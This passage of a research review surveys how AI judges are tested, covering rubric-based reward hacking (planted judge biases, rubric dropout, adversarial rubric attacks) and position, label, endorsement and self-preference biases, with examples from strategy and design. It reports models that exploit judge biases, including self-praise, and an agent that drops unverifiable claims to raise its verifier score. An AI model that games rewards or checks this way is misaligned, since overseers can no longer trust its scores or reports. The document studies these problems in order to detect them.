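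However, the judges without the rubric were still told to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it penalises what the rubric had encouraged. The experiment therefore shows that the two standards conflict, and doctors would have to judge which model gives better advice. The conflict was much milder on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

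Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They measure how closely the model's ordinary answers resemble those it writes when it can read the rubric. When the resemblance stops growing, further training is probably not helping. The measure closely tracked the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), but it also relies on the rubric as the standard, so it can't reveal a criterion the rubric is missing.

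### Planting a known bias

True quality can't be observed directly, so Wang and colleagues deliberately added a bias to the scoring in their June 2026 study. One AI judge scored answers normally. Another added 0.5 whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, either certain words, a phrase of blessing, self-praise or a particular format. The model in training received the total, while the researchers could see both scores. They used the normal score as a stand-in for true quality, although it also came from an AI judge.

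They tested each of the four biases on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations, starting as early as step 68 and as late as step 478.

The model learned to exploit a bias sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. Self-praise was more common in poor answers at first, and the model took more than 450 steps to exploit it on each task. This makes it harder to choose what to reward, because a feature that accompanies good work, as page length sometimes does, can pass a test of agreement with experts and still be quick to exploit.

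Some of the damage was severe. Training with the bias towards self-praise lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4. Scores from a different AI judge did not always reveal the damage. On Arena-Hard, a general test that uses a judge to compare answers, the self-praising model from the instruction task scored 10.5, while the model trained without the bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the second judge rewarded some of the same habits, as in the invented example where the reference shares the training judge's bias.

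They also built an AI agent that reads training records and looks for when hacking begins, without access to the planted bias. Its best version was off by an average of 20 steps. That comparison used only the six runs with hacking, so it doesn't show how often the agent raises false alarms.

### Dropping criteria at random

If a rubric never changes, a model can learn a trick that satisfies the same criterion every time. For example, it might open every answer with a bulleted summary because the rubric asks for good organisation. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to prevent this by leaving out a random share of the criteria at each training step. They score all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable.

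The training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the reference judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much to run. When no criteria were dropped, an 8-billion-parameter model's score on medical questions reached 31.2% with the reference judge around step 240 and then fell, while its score with the training judge kept rising to 72%. The table shows the effect of dropping about half the criteria.

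| Reference judge's score | Best | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, dropout | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, dropout | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropout is most useful to a team that can't tell when to stop training. A team that can run regular reference checks would gain more by stopping at the peak, where even the model trained on the full rubric scored 67.5%.

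The medical gains are also uncertain, because the researchers ran almost every setting only once. They ran dropout twice on a 4-billion-parameter medical model, which averaged 26.2% in the first run and 23.1% in the second. The model trained on the full rubric averaged 23.2%, so dropout gained three points in the first run and nothing in the second. The seven-point gain in science is more convincing.

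A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being removed, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Treating them as a block raises this to 50%. Block Dropout beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in the reported comparisons. But the 2.8 comes from the later of two pairs of runs, and in the earlier pair Block Dropout did 1.1 points worse.

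Yang, Guo and colleagues treat divergence between the two judges' scores as evidence of hacking, because a constant bias in either judge couldn't cause it. But a reference judge biased against the trained model's new style could also cause it.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Random dropout can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a system that searches for missing criteria before training begins. An attacking model writes an answer that satisfies the whole rubric but has a serious defect. In one example, the rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, and the attacking model's answer does so but adds that Paris is in Asia. If a separate AI judge confirms the defect, another model repairs the rubric. The system keeps the repair only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing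 model approves the change. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

This is adversarial probing with the rubric as the target, and the bad answer comes close to demonstrating a flaw in it. Across nine sets of paired answers, rubrics written without any attack picked the better answer 70.1% of the time. That rose to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects and to 77.1% with the full method, so having a concrete answer mattered. The best competing method reached 74.0%. Models trained on RubricArmor's rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

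The evidence that RubricArmor prevents reward hacking is only indirect. Its models kept their lead on measures that correct for length or style, which suggests they weren't winning through padding. But GPT-4.1 judged these comparisons, and the study by default used the smaller GPT-4.1-mini to mark answers against a rubric, so the two may share preferences. The method also takes many model calls for each rubric. If the judge that confirms defects wrongly accepts one, that mistake becomes a criterion, and the rubric will keep missing any defect the judge can't recognise.

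The measured success rate of attacks also depends on the checker. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tested AI-written rubrics on tasks that nobody can complete from the evidence provided. In 45 difficult cases, attackers exploited even the best generator's rubrics 36% of the time. For one generator, the researchers kept the rubrics, attacks and judges' scores the same and changed only the set-up that decided whether an attack counted. The success rate was 33.3%, 75.6% or 66.7%, depending on the set-up.

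### Deleting claims to pass a check

A model can also raise its score by giving the verifier less to check. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) studies an AI agent that designs machine-learning systems and explains its choices. To test a claim that some input matters, the verifier removes the input, retrains the system and measures how far its accuracy falls. The basic score is the average fall across all claims.

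Suppose an agent makes four claims, and the falls are 4, 2, 0 and 0 percentage points, an average of 1.5. If the agent deletes the two claims that made no difference, the average doubles to 3, although the system it designed hasn't changed. The version that Lee and colleagues ran tests some claims together, so deleting such claims doesn't always raise the score.

When the researchers explained the scoring rule and told the agent to make fewer claims, it reduced the number of claims by 18% to 35% on four of six datasets. It didn't discover this tactic on its own, even when the verifier's score was weighted heavily. This is only weakly reassuring because the runs were short and the feedback never included the number of claims.

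The agent became more selective when it could test claims before submitting them. On a credit-scoring task, the share of its claims that passed rose from 40% to 50%, but the explanation's score on held-out data fell from 0.034 to 0.016. Part of that fall may come from special scoring rules for small systems.

The same trick works with a business plan. If an AI system is rewarded for the share of its claims that pass checking, it can score well by stating the budget correctly and saying nothing about demand. As with the restaurant's page, the list of required claims should come from the brief, and the evaluator should report how many of them the plan leaves out.

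### Applying the results to design and strategy

Most of this evidence comes from medicine and science. The experiments with planted biases also covered instruction-following, RubricArmor trained models on general chat requests, and the self-checking agent designed machine-learning systems. None of these studies trained a model to produce page layouts or business plans.

A growing bias can mislead any judge in any field. But a reference judge is useful only if it tracks quality more closely than the training judge does on the kind of work the model produces after training. Mahmoud and colleagues could test their panel against experts marking fairly specific medical and scientific criteria. Such a test is harder in design, because the graphic designers in TASTE agreed so little that their verdicts can't clearly show which of two AI judges is better.

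The reference judge should also have different biases from the judge used in training. Choosing a model from another company may help, but models from different companies can still share errors, as judges on a panel do. If both judges favor fashionable layouts, both scores will rise as every page comes to look the same. So designers should regularly judge some of the pages themselves, which the landing-page system's quarantine rule allows.

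Held-out judges should see the client's brief but not the rubric. A rubric for a landing page might ask for customer quotes, prices, answers to common questions and a sign-up button. A model can supply all of these and still produce a page so crowded that visitors leave.

Developers must also not use the reference judge to guide their own choices. If a team tries twenty training set-ups and keeps the one that the judge scores highest, it has started to optimise for that judge and needs a new one for the final check.

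A reference judge has to score a strategic plan before its outcome is known. If the training judge's score for market-entry plans rises while the reference judge's falls, the developers have good reason to stop and read the plans. If both scores rise, the plans may be better, or both judges may be giving higher scores to confident sales forecasts.

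## Bias tests when some influences on a judgement are legitimate

Suppose an AI judge gives a market-entry plan a higher mark when its sales forecast sounds more confident. An evaluator can detect this by having the judge mark two versions of the plan that differ only in the forecast's tone. A difference in marks shows that tone influenced the judge, but that influence is a bias only if tone shouldn't have mattered.

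A judge is biased when a factor irrelevant to the task affects its verdict. A bias test changes one such factor, keeps everything else the same and measures how far the verdict moves. The test can't establish that the factor is irrelevant, because that depends on what the judgement is for. For example, a confident tone is irrelevant if a board wants to know whether a plan's forecast is realistic, but relevant if it wants to know how investors will react to the plan.

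### Deciding what should matter

Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, build this decision into a test of judges that mark answers to questions about pictures. Some of their changes should lower the mark, such as swapping the picture for an unrelated one. Others should leave it alone, such as a minor visual alteration. If y is the original mark out of ten and ŷ the mark after the change, the two measures are averages of

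response to a relevant change = max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1)

stability under an irrelevant change = 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

If the wrong picture lowers a mark from 9 to 5, the response is 0.5. If a minor alteration lowers it from 9 to 8, the stability is 0.875. A judge that gives every answer a 9 has perfect stability and zero response, so stability alone is poor evidence of good judgement. GPT-5.1 was slightly more stable than Claude Opus 4.5 under minor alterations (0.867 against 0.842), but it responded far less to the wrong picture (0.296 against 0.959). Some of its stability may come from giving pictures little weight.

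A slight change of colour rarely changes what a picture shows, but it may matter a great deal to the quality of a poster. An evaluator who used this test for graphic design could penalise judges for responding to a relevant difference in the design.

The table applies the same reasoning to six factors that often influence judgements of designs and plans.

| Factor | When it should not matter | When it may matter |
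|---|---|---|
| Order in which the judge sees two works | Almost always | Hardly ever |
| Length | The extra text repeats what is already there | The brief sets a limit, or the extra text answers it |
| Visual polish | The judge is comparing the strategies in two slide decks | The work is a finished page for customers |
| Author's name | The question is whether the argument holds | The question is whether this team can carry out the plan |
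| The judge's own authorship | Almost always | Hardly ever |
| Client's culture | The judge is checking the arithmetic | The judge is assessing humour, colours or forms of address |

Order and the judge's own authorship are the easiest factors to test because almost nobody argues that they should affect a judgement. For the other four, two evaluators could run the same test, get the same result and disagree about whether it shows a bias.

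### Testing a disputed factor

An evaluator can make such a test informative by settling the purpose first:

1. Write down who will use the work and what for.
2. State whether the factor should affect the verdict for that purpose, and in which direction.
3. Make pairs that differ only in that factor.
4. Show each pair in both orders, several times.
5. Compare the change in verdicts with the change that occurs when nothing differs.

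A test for length bias needs an extra version of each document, because longer documents usually contain more information. Suppose the board of the cargo-bike company wants a plan it can read in ten minutes and act on. The evaluator takes 100 short plans and makes two longer versions of each, one that adds only repetition and one that adds useful facts, such as the distributor's notice period. Both versions are the same length and take under ten minutes to read.

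If the judge prefers the informative version to the short one in 75 cases, and the padded version to the short one in 70, most of its preference for the informative version is probably for length. An evaluator who tested only the informative version would miss this and might conclude that the judge rewards substance.

Without matched versions, length and quality are hard to separate. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 6,000 comparisons of AI-written research proposals from 105 computer scientists. When the two systems behind a pair were about equally strong, the scientists chose the longer proposal 55.8% of the time. The rate ranged from 52.8% for novelty to 58.7% for specificity.

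This pattern could be a bias, but the specificity criterion called for concrete technical detail, which takes space. A statistical adjustment for length changed the ranking of systems most on specificity, where the influence of length is most likely to be legitimate. The adjustment may therefore have removed some real differences in quality along with any bias.

*Reliability without Validity* measured length bias as the correlation between the difference in length between answers and the judge's verdict. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chatbot questions, the correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This suggests that crude padding didn't sway them, but a correlation can't show how much weight length should have. If longer answers were better on average, an unbiased judge would show a positive correlation. The paper also limits its conclusion to the single set of instructions it gave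 the judges.

### Order and repetition

To test for order effects, an evaluator shows the judge the same two works twice, swapping their positions the second time. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes. Position bias is how far the first position's share of wins is from one half.

Suppose two judges each compare 100 pairs in both orders, and each changes its verdict on 20 pairs. On those 20, the first judge always picks whichever work comes first. It gives the first position 120 of its 200 verdicts, or 60%, so its position bias is 0.10. The second judge picks whichever work comes first in ten of its 20 pairs and whichever comes second in the other ten. Its flip rate is also 20%, but its position bias is zero. Either judge would be unreliable on a single pair, but only the first would systematically favour a company whose plan always came first.

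*Reliability without Validity* compares position bias with repeatability, which is how consistent a judge's judgements are when it is given the same material again. The small model Qwen 3 8B had both the highest repeatability in the study (0.992) and the highest position bias (0.192). Gemini 2.5 Flash was similar, at 0.988 and 0.125. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but useless. High repeatability was also likely because the study used temperature 0, where a model nearly always picks its most probable next word.

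The exact bias figures may not be reliable. Without ties, position bias can't exceed half the flip rate. Llama 3.3 70B's flip rate on MT-Bench was 7.7%, so its bias should be at most 0.039, but the study reports 0.057. Ties may explain the difference, since a judge that declares many ties picks the first answer less than half the time even if it doesn't favour the second. If so, ties could also account for part of Qwen's 0.192.

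Stronger models had less position bias, at 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, low bias on one set of questions doesn't guarantee low bias on another. For the 16 judges tested on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench, a harder set whose answers are objectively right or wrong, the median flip rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench.

A judge's verdict can also change when the same comparison is repeated. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each, at the default temperature and in random order. On average, 13.6% of runs disagreed with the judge's most common verdict for that pair. The median was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other, so a minority of difficult pairs caused most of the disagreement. About 28% of pairs had a disagreement rate above 20%. If 20% of runs disagree and there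 are no ties, a second run reverses the first 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

On average, it took 11 votes for the majority to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. Repeated voting reduces noise, but if every vote uses the same order, it also makes a verdict caused by that order look more reliable.

The judges often chose a winner even when their separate marks for the two answers were nearly equal. Yagubyan interprets this as a sign that forcing a choice exaggerates small differences. It may, but the answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of ten, so close to the top of the scale that the marks could not differ much. Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of the 29 questions. The order was random in every run, so the judge may instead have preferred the answers the study calls A.

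### Labels, endorsements and wording

When evaluators swap the order of two works, they often change each work's letter (A or B) too, which mixes any position bias with any letter bias. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (Agrawal and Mamidi, 2026) separated the two by testing all four combinations of position and letter. The study audited three models that return a choice or a score without explanation, using 9,000 items that people had already rated for humour, helpfulness or summary quality. The texts stayed the same across all 702,000 judgements.

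The table shows how each change altered the probability of choosing a summary, in percentage points.

| Change | Jev | Clef Flash | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| It comes first instead of second | −6.1 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Its label is B instead of A | −0.5 | +8.2 | −1.4 |
| Its claimed author is human instead of AI | +13.7 | +32.1 | +7.0 |
| It has the claimed support of 80% of readers instead of 20% | +12.7 | +7.1 | +22.6 |

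An ordinary order test would have found no order bias in Clef Flash if it varied position separately from the letters. If letters and positions changed together, the model's preference for the letter B might have looked like an order bias. That preference wasn't stable either, since the model favoured A by 8.6 points on jokes.

Endorsements had the most consistent effect: every model was more likely to choose the endorsed text, on every task. When the researchers swapped the endorsements within pairs of jokes, Perplexity Decider changed its choice in 40.4% of cases, compared with 0.08% when they repeated the same request. Of the three models, it was the most consistent across repeated requests and the most easily swayed by endorsements.

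Whether this is a bias depends on the task. If 80% of readers really preferred one joke, that is good evidence that most people would find it funnier, and a judge asked to predict popularity should use it. Agrawal and Mamidi told the models to judge only the text and treat the feedback as separate, so the models should have ignored the endorsement. A referee likewise needs to judge independently of an earlier reviewer's opinion, as in the tests that gave agent judges false notes.

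The audit also asked the models which text was *worse*. Clef Flash often gave the same answer whichever way the question was put, and in 67.7% of the helpfulness pairs it named the same response as both the more and the less helpful. The test works without a definition of helpfulness, because opposite questions can't have the same answer unless the responses tie.

Changing the rating scale had a subtler effect. A seven-level scale lowered Jev's humour ratings by 7.6% of the full range, but the ranking of texts stayed almost the same across its alternative scales and tasks. Such a shift wouldn't matter to a client choosing the best of ten designs, but it could lead a client who accepts everything above a fixed mark to reject good designs.

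*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour their own work. To remove differences in writing style, the researchers had ten models each repeatedly choose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200. The models then scored all the selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made them.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average marks, but models that rated their own selections highly also tended to get high marks from other judges. The researchers adjusted for this and for each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar marks. The average self-preference then fell to 0.003 points. An average near zero doesn't show that every judge is unbiased, because some may favour their own work while others mark it down.

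In a second experiment, the judges saw selections to which they had previously given similar marks. Each was labelled as the judge's own or as another model's, and half the labels were false. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its mark by 0.43 points on average, whoever had made it, and all ten judges gave higher marks under that label. The selection's true origin had almost no effect on its mark.

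The label also affected marks for research proposals, though less. It raised the overall mark by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale and the novelty mark by slightly more, but lowered the feasibility mark by about 0.1. Shifts this small matter mainly when two proposals have similar marks. They are easy to avoid by not telling the judge who wrote the work, but prompting a model to review and improve "your previous draft" supplies the label.

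### Sixty business models, twice

Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied these problems in strategy in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*. They used two sets of 60 business models, one written by AI and the other entered in a competition. Language models from five companies compared pairs of business models within the same industry and predicted which was more likely to succeed. The researchers varied the instructions and the role the language models had to adopt, such as founder, investor or industry expert, and showed each pair in both orders.

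The Harvard Business School AI Institute gives the detailed results in *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*. The table shows how often a judge chose the same business model after the order changed.

| Business models | Judge and instructions | Same choice in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | GPT-4 Turbo, with step-by-step reasoning | 80.9% |
| Written by AI | Claude 2, basic | 42.2% |
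| From the competition | Llama 3, basic | 78.1% |
| From the competition | GPT-3.5, with step-by-step reasoning | 29.9% |

A judge choosing at random would pick the same business model both times in half of all pairs. GPT-3.5's 29.9% is worse than random, probably because it usually picked the same position regardless of which business model was there.

Doshi and colleagues then combined the verdicts across models, roles and instructions, and ranked each business model by the share of comparisons it won. In both sets, these shares correlated at about 0.67 with those from human experts. Rank order agreed less closely for the AI-written set (0.463, similar to non-experts) than for the competition entries (0.72). The combined ranking put the experts' favourite first in five of ten industries in the first set and four of ten in the second. With an average of six business models per industry,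 guessing would pick the favourite in one or two.

These results show that many unreliable verdicts can be combined into a useful ranking. The ranking was compared with experts' opinions, not with how the businesses performed, so the results don't show whether it predicts success.

The judges in this study are several generations old, and the closest newer measurements concern research ideas. In Chen and colleagues' study, ten more recent judges gave the same overall verdict in both orders for 70.6% to 92.5% of pairs, compared with 45.0% for GPT-4o. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), the still newer Claude Opus 4.8 did so for only 72.3% to 76.0% when judging significance and clarity. Order effects have shrunk since GPT-3.5, but an evaluator still has to check for them.

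Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-evaluator in Strategy Research*, returned to the business-model task with a single pair of descriptions and changed one part of the request at a time. Most of their tests used GPT-4o. They treat all of the resulting changes as signs of instability, but the case for that varies:

- Moving the phrase about the investor's viewpoint to the end of the question shifted the result by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other wordings. Since the meaning stayed the same, this is a clear fault.
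- Asking which model was better *written*, instead of which was more likely to succeed, shifted the result by 12 to 13 points. Different questions may have different answers, so this could be correct.
- Adding that Peter Thiel or Elon Musk backed one of the models shifted the result by about 13 points compared with an unknown name. That would be a bias in judging the idea, but a famous backer can bring money and contacts, which affect the chance of success.
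- Asking the judge to answer as an environmental activist instead of a founder shifted the result by 85 points. If success means profit, the two should agree. If the activist counts lower emissions as success, they needn't. The prompt didn't define success.

The sizes of these shifts may also be specific to one pair of business models. The list shows why an evaluator should decide which influences are legitimate before seeing the results, since almost any influence is easy to justify afterwards.

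### What averaging removes

Averaging over both orders removes position bias for a simple reason. Suppose a judge scores how much better plan X is than plan Y. Let q be the true difference in quality, s a preference that all the models share, i a preference peculiar to this model, and b the advantage of coming first. Leaving out random noise, the judge's scores are

X first: q + s + i + b

Y first: q + s + i − b

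The average of the two is q + s + i, because b cancels out. Averaging over many models whose peculiar preferences point in different directions then brings i close to zero. But s is the same for every model, so the result approaches q + s rather than q.

Suppose plan Y is slightly better (q = −0.2), but plan X is written in a confident style that all the models like (s = 0.5). With b = 0.8 and no peculiar preference, the judge scores X's advantage at +1.1 when X comes first and −0.5 when Y does. Averaging the two orders gives +0.3, so the worse plan wins. Adding more models that like this style wouldn't help, as with panels whose members share errors.

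If the judge returns only a verdict, a strong order effect makes each plan win once across the two orders. The resulting tie hides small differences in quality, although comparisons with other plans may still reveal them. This helps explain how Doshi and colleagues got a useful ranking from such inconsistent judges. They found that adding evaluations helped more than adding variety.

In Chen and colleagues' study, the size of a judge's order effect had little relation to how often it agreed with the experts. Qwen3-Max gave the same verdict in both orders for 92.5% of pairs and DeepSeek V3.2 for 71.3%, yet both agreed with the experts about 67% of the time. Averaging over both orders barely changed the ten newer judges' agreement with the experts, which was still only about 63% to 70%. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the experts themselves, who agreed with one another on 56.8%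 of the pairs that several of them reviewed.

The gap may also include preferences that the models share. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict on 82.0% of 150 pairs of research ideas. Each model agreed with people on about 64% or 65% of the pairs, and people agreed with one another on 44.0%. But most of the human disagreements involved one person declaring a tie. People chose opposite winners in only 10% of cases, and the two models did so in 6.7%. The models' agreement may reflect shared preferences or a similar use of ties.

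In the newest of these results, a single AI judge agreed with experts about as closely as they agreed with one another. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and GPT-6 Astra scored 72 research ideas, all generated by GPT-6 Astra. The experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with one another, and the model's had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs. If the model raised every score by the same amount because the ideas were its own, the correlation wouldn't change. But a bias it shares with the experts would raise the correlation, just as it raises an agreement rate.

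Averaging can also remove differences that ought to remain. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) collected about 3,000 expert scores for 300 product ideas on criteria such as technical validity and market size. The experts often disagreed about exact scores but agreed more about which ideas belonged in a broad selection. AI judges fitted to one expert matched that expert better than judges fitted to the pooled scores did. This suggests that some of the variation pooling treats as noise came from consistent differences between experts, which could reflect either legitimate priorities or personal biases.

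The cargo-bike company's board can tell whether a low score reflects a legitimate concern or a bias by asking its members to explain their scores. If one member marks the Lisbon plan down because a failed launch would threaten the company's loan, the board should discuss that risk before averaging the scores. If another marks the plan down because it came last in a long meeting, the board should have that member reread it.

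## Consistency tests when the answer should change with the context

Suppose an AI judge gives the cargo-bike company's plan a 30% chance of making a profit in Portugal within three years, and in another session gives the same plan a 50% chance of doing so within two. Nobody knows the true chances, but a company that makes a profit within two years has also made one within three, so the two-year chance can't be higher and at least one of the judge's answers is wrong.

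A consistency test looks for conflicts among several verdicts by one judge. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) gave an early general statement of the method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They assume that every question has a true answer, even if nobody can find it. The tester picks questions whose true answers must be related in a known way. If the model's answers break that relation, at least one is wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

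Fluri and colleagues applied consistency tests to chess, forecasting and legal decisions. In chess, rotating or mirroring a board with no pawns and no castling doesn't change who is winning. Leela Chess Zero, an engine far stronger than any human player, rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of the 200,000 positions tested.

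In a test of bail decisions, GPT-3.5-turbo judged the records of 1,560 suspects, along with versions altered to make each record better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail to a suspect but granted it when the same suspect had a worse record.

GPT-4 was also told to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, to try to make its forecasts more consistent. The table shows how often its forecasts seriously broke three rules.

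| Rule | Ordinary prompt | Prompt about opposites |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Conditional forecasts obey Bayes' rule | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The prompt fixed most violations of the rule it addressed but did not reduce violations of the other two, which rose by amounts small enough to be chance. These models are old, but the result suggests that training a judge to pass one consistency test may not help it pass others.

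Passing the tests also proves little. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question obeys all three rules and knows nothing.

### When two cases only look alike

The rules of chess guarantee that a mirrored position has the same value, but nothing guarantees that a design or plan keeps its value when the context changes. A judge can rate empty space as good on an undertaker's page and bad on a supermarket's page of weekly offers without contradicting itself. Different verdicts conflict only if the cases are alike in every relevant respect.

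The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that reasons in general depend on context. Normally, if something looks red, that is a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Similarly, a low price is a reason to buy road salt but makes buyers suspicious of a parachute. If Dancy is right, an evaluator can't check a judge's consistency by testing whether the judge always gives each feature the same weight.

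Even the bail test assumes that a longer criminal record counts against a suspect. It usually does, but a record showing that the suspect attended every earlier hearing might count in favour of bail. Fluri and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the number and seriousness of the crimes.

### The two-by-two test

As with the judges that marked answers about pictures, an evaluator needs to know whether a verdict changes when something relevant changes and stays the same otherwise.

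| | The verdict changes | The verdict stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **A relevant detail changes** | Expected change | Missed change |
| **An irrelevant detail changes** | Unwarranted change | Expected stability |

A simple score combines the two rows:

score = share of relevant edits that change the verdict − share of irrelevant edits that change it

Suppose a judge chooses between a playful logo and a sober one for each of 100 clients. The evaluator then changes each client's business so that the other logo becomes the right choice, for example from a trampoline park to a funeral home. In a separate run, the evaluator changes only the client's name. If the judge changes its choice in 70 cases when the business changes and in 20 when the name changes, it scores 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50.

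A judge that always picks the sober logo never changes its choice, so it scores 0 − 0 = 0. A judge that tosses a coin changes its choice about half the time whatever the edit, so it scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A judge that changes its choice after every edit scores 1 − 1 = 0. A perfect judge scores 1.

With 100 edits of each kind, the 95% interval around the score of 0.50 runs from about 0.38 to 0.62. The score also depends on how obvious the edits are. Undertakers and trampoline parks are easy to tell apart, so a judge that scores well on that pair may still miss the difference between a private bank and a savings app.

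Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured both rates for seven AI judges, most of them small or inexpensive models. The judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Relevant edits made a claim exceed its evidence, for instance by extending a finding from one river basin to all basins or by deleting "may". Irrelevant edits changed the formatting, tone or word order. The researchers set each judge's threshold so that at most 10% of the irrelevant edits changed its verdict. The scores in the last column are calculated from their figures.

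| Judge | Verdict changed after a relevant edit | Verdict changed after an irrelevant edit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.1% | 8.3% | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 40.8% | 3.2% | 0.38 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.3% | 2.1% | 0.07 |
| Average of all seven | 31.9% | 5.5% | 0.26 |

On stability alone, Llama 4 Scout would tie for first place. It was stable mainly because it noticed hardly anything.

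Chen and colleagues reasonably argue against reducing the two rates to one number. A score of 0.30 could come from a judge that responds to 30% of relevant edits and no irrelevant ones, or from one that responds to 80% of relevant edits and 50% of irrelevant ones. A client can rely on a changed verdict from the first judge but not from the second. Evaluators should report both rates next to the score.

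Sorting the edits into relevant and irrelevant ones took considerable judgement. Three people checked every edit, and only 96 of the 190 meant to be irrelevant passed. Some early ones added phrases such as "as is well known", which makes a claim of its own. Even after the researchers removed such phrases, the three readers could not agree on whether naming something more precisely changes what a sentence claims. Edits to a page layout will be harder to sort than edits to single sentences.

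A small model did badly on a similar test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). The researchers altered answers to health questions so that the verdict on a criterion should have reversed in all 493 pairs. The model's verdict reversed in 37.7% of them, although a few of the pairs may have been faulty.

### When the standard changes instead of the work

An evaluator can also keep the work the same and change the standard. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 AI judges written policies on which requests to a chatbot count as unsafe. Two altered policies should each have changed more than 15% of the verdicts on a set of requests in four languages, but the judges changed about 5% on average.

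The judges were about as accurate with no policy as with the standard one. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem, because the standard policy required what the judges already did.

The judges could follow an unfamiliar policy when it didn't conflict with their training. When the policy said that only ball sports were unsafe, most of them applied it correctly. When the researchers replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts under the altered policies as they had with the original labels. This suggests that they understood the policies but that the word "unsafe" already had a fixed meaning for them. Words such as "professional" could cause the same problem in a design brief, so the brief should spell out what the client means by them.

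Judges respond to some changes of standard, as the earlier comparison of strict and lenient safety rubrics showed, so an evaluator has to test the particular change that matters to the client.

### Strategic advice that hardly depends on the company

Strategy is a natural place for this test because the right strategy is supposed to depend on the company. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, made language models choose one side of seven common dilemmas:

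- explore new markets or get more out of the existing business;
- centralise authority or decentralise it;
- favour short-term or long-term performance;
- compete with other companies or collaborate with them;
- pursue radical or incremental innovation;
- differentiate the product or compete on cost;
- automate jobs or use technology to support the people who do them.

They first asked seven models each question 50 times. Almost all the models strongly preferred differentiation, long-term performance and supporting workers. The models differed substantially only on exploring new markets.

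The researchers then tested only ChatGPT, running GPT-5. In more than 15,000 trials they varied the prompt, for example by asking for pros and cons or promising a reward. These changes hardly affected the choices on differentiation and on supporting workers, where the share of favoured answers fell by less than 2%. On the other five dilemmas the share typically moved by 22%, mostly because of the order of the options. Reversing the order alone made the favoured answer 19% less likely.

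In another 15,000 or more trials, Romasanta and colleagues varied how much detail they gave about the organisation, which might be a bank, a technology start-up or a non-profit. This raised or lowered the share of favoured answers by 11% on average. They conclude that context doesn't remove the model's biases.

The figures don't quite establish that, because they describe overall shares, not how often the advice changed. Suppose ChatGPT recommends differentiation to 80 out of 100 companies when it knows nothing about them. After reading their descriptions, it switches 20 of those 80 to competing on cost and switches the 20 companies outside that group to differentiation. The share is still 80%, although the advice changed for 40 companies.

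The researchers also didn't decide in advance which answer was right for each organisation. A shift of 11 points might be right if 11 companies in 100 should have received different advice, but it was far too small if 40 should have. An even split between the options isn't the right benchmark for a question without context either, since one option may suit most companies.

The order effect is a clear fault whatever the right answers are. But subtracting 19 from 11 wouldn't give a score on the two-by-two test, because the numbers come from different trials and neither is a count of changed verdicts.

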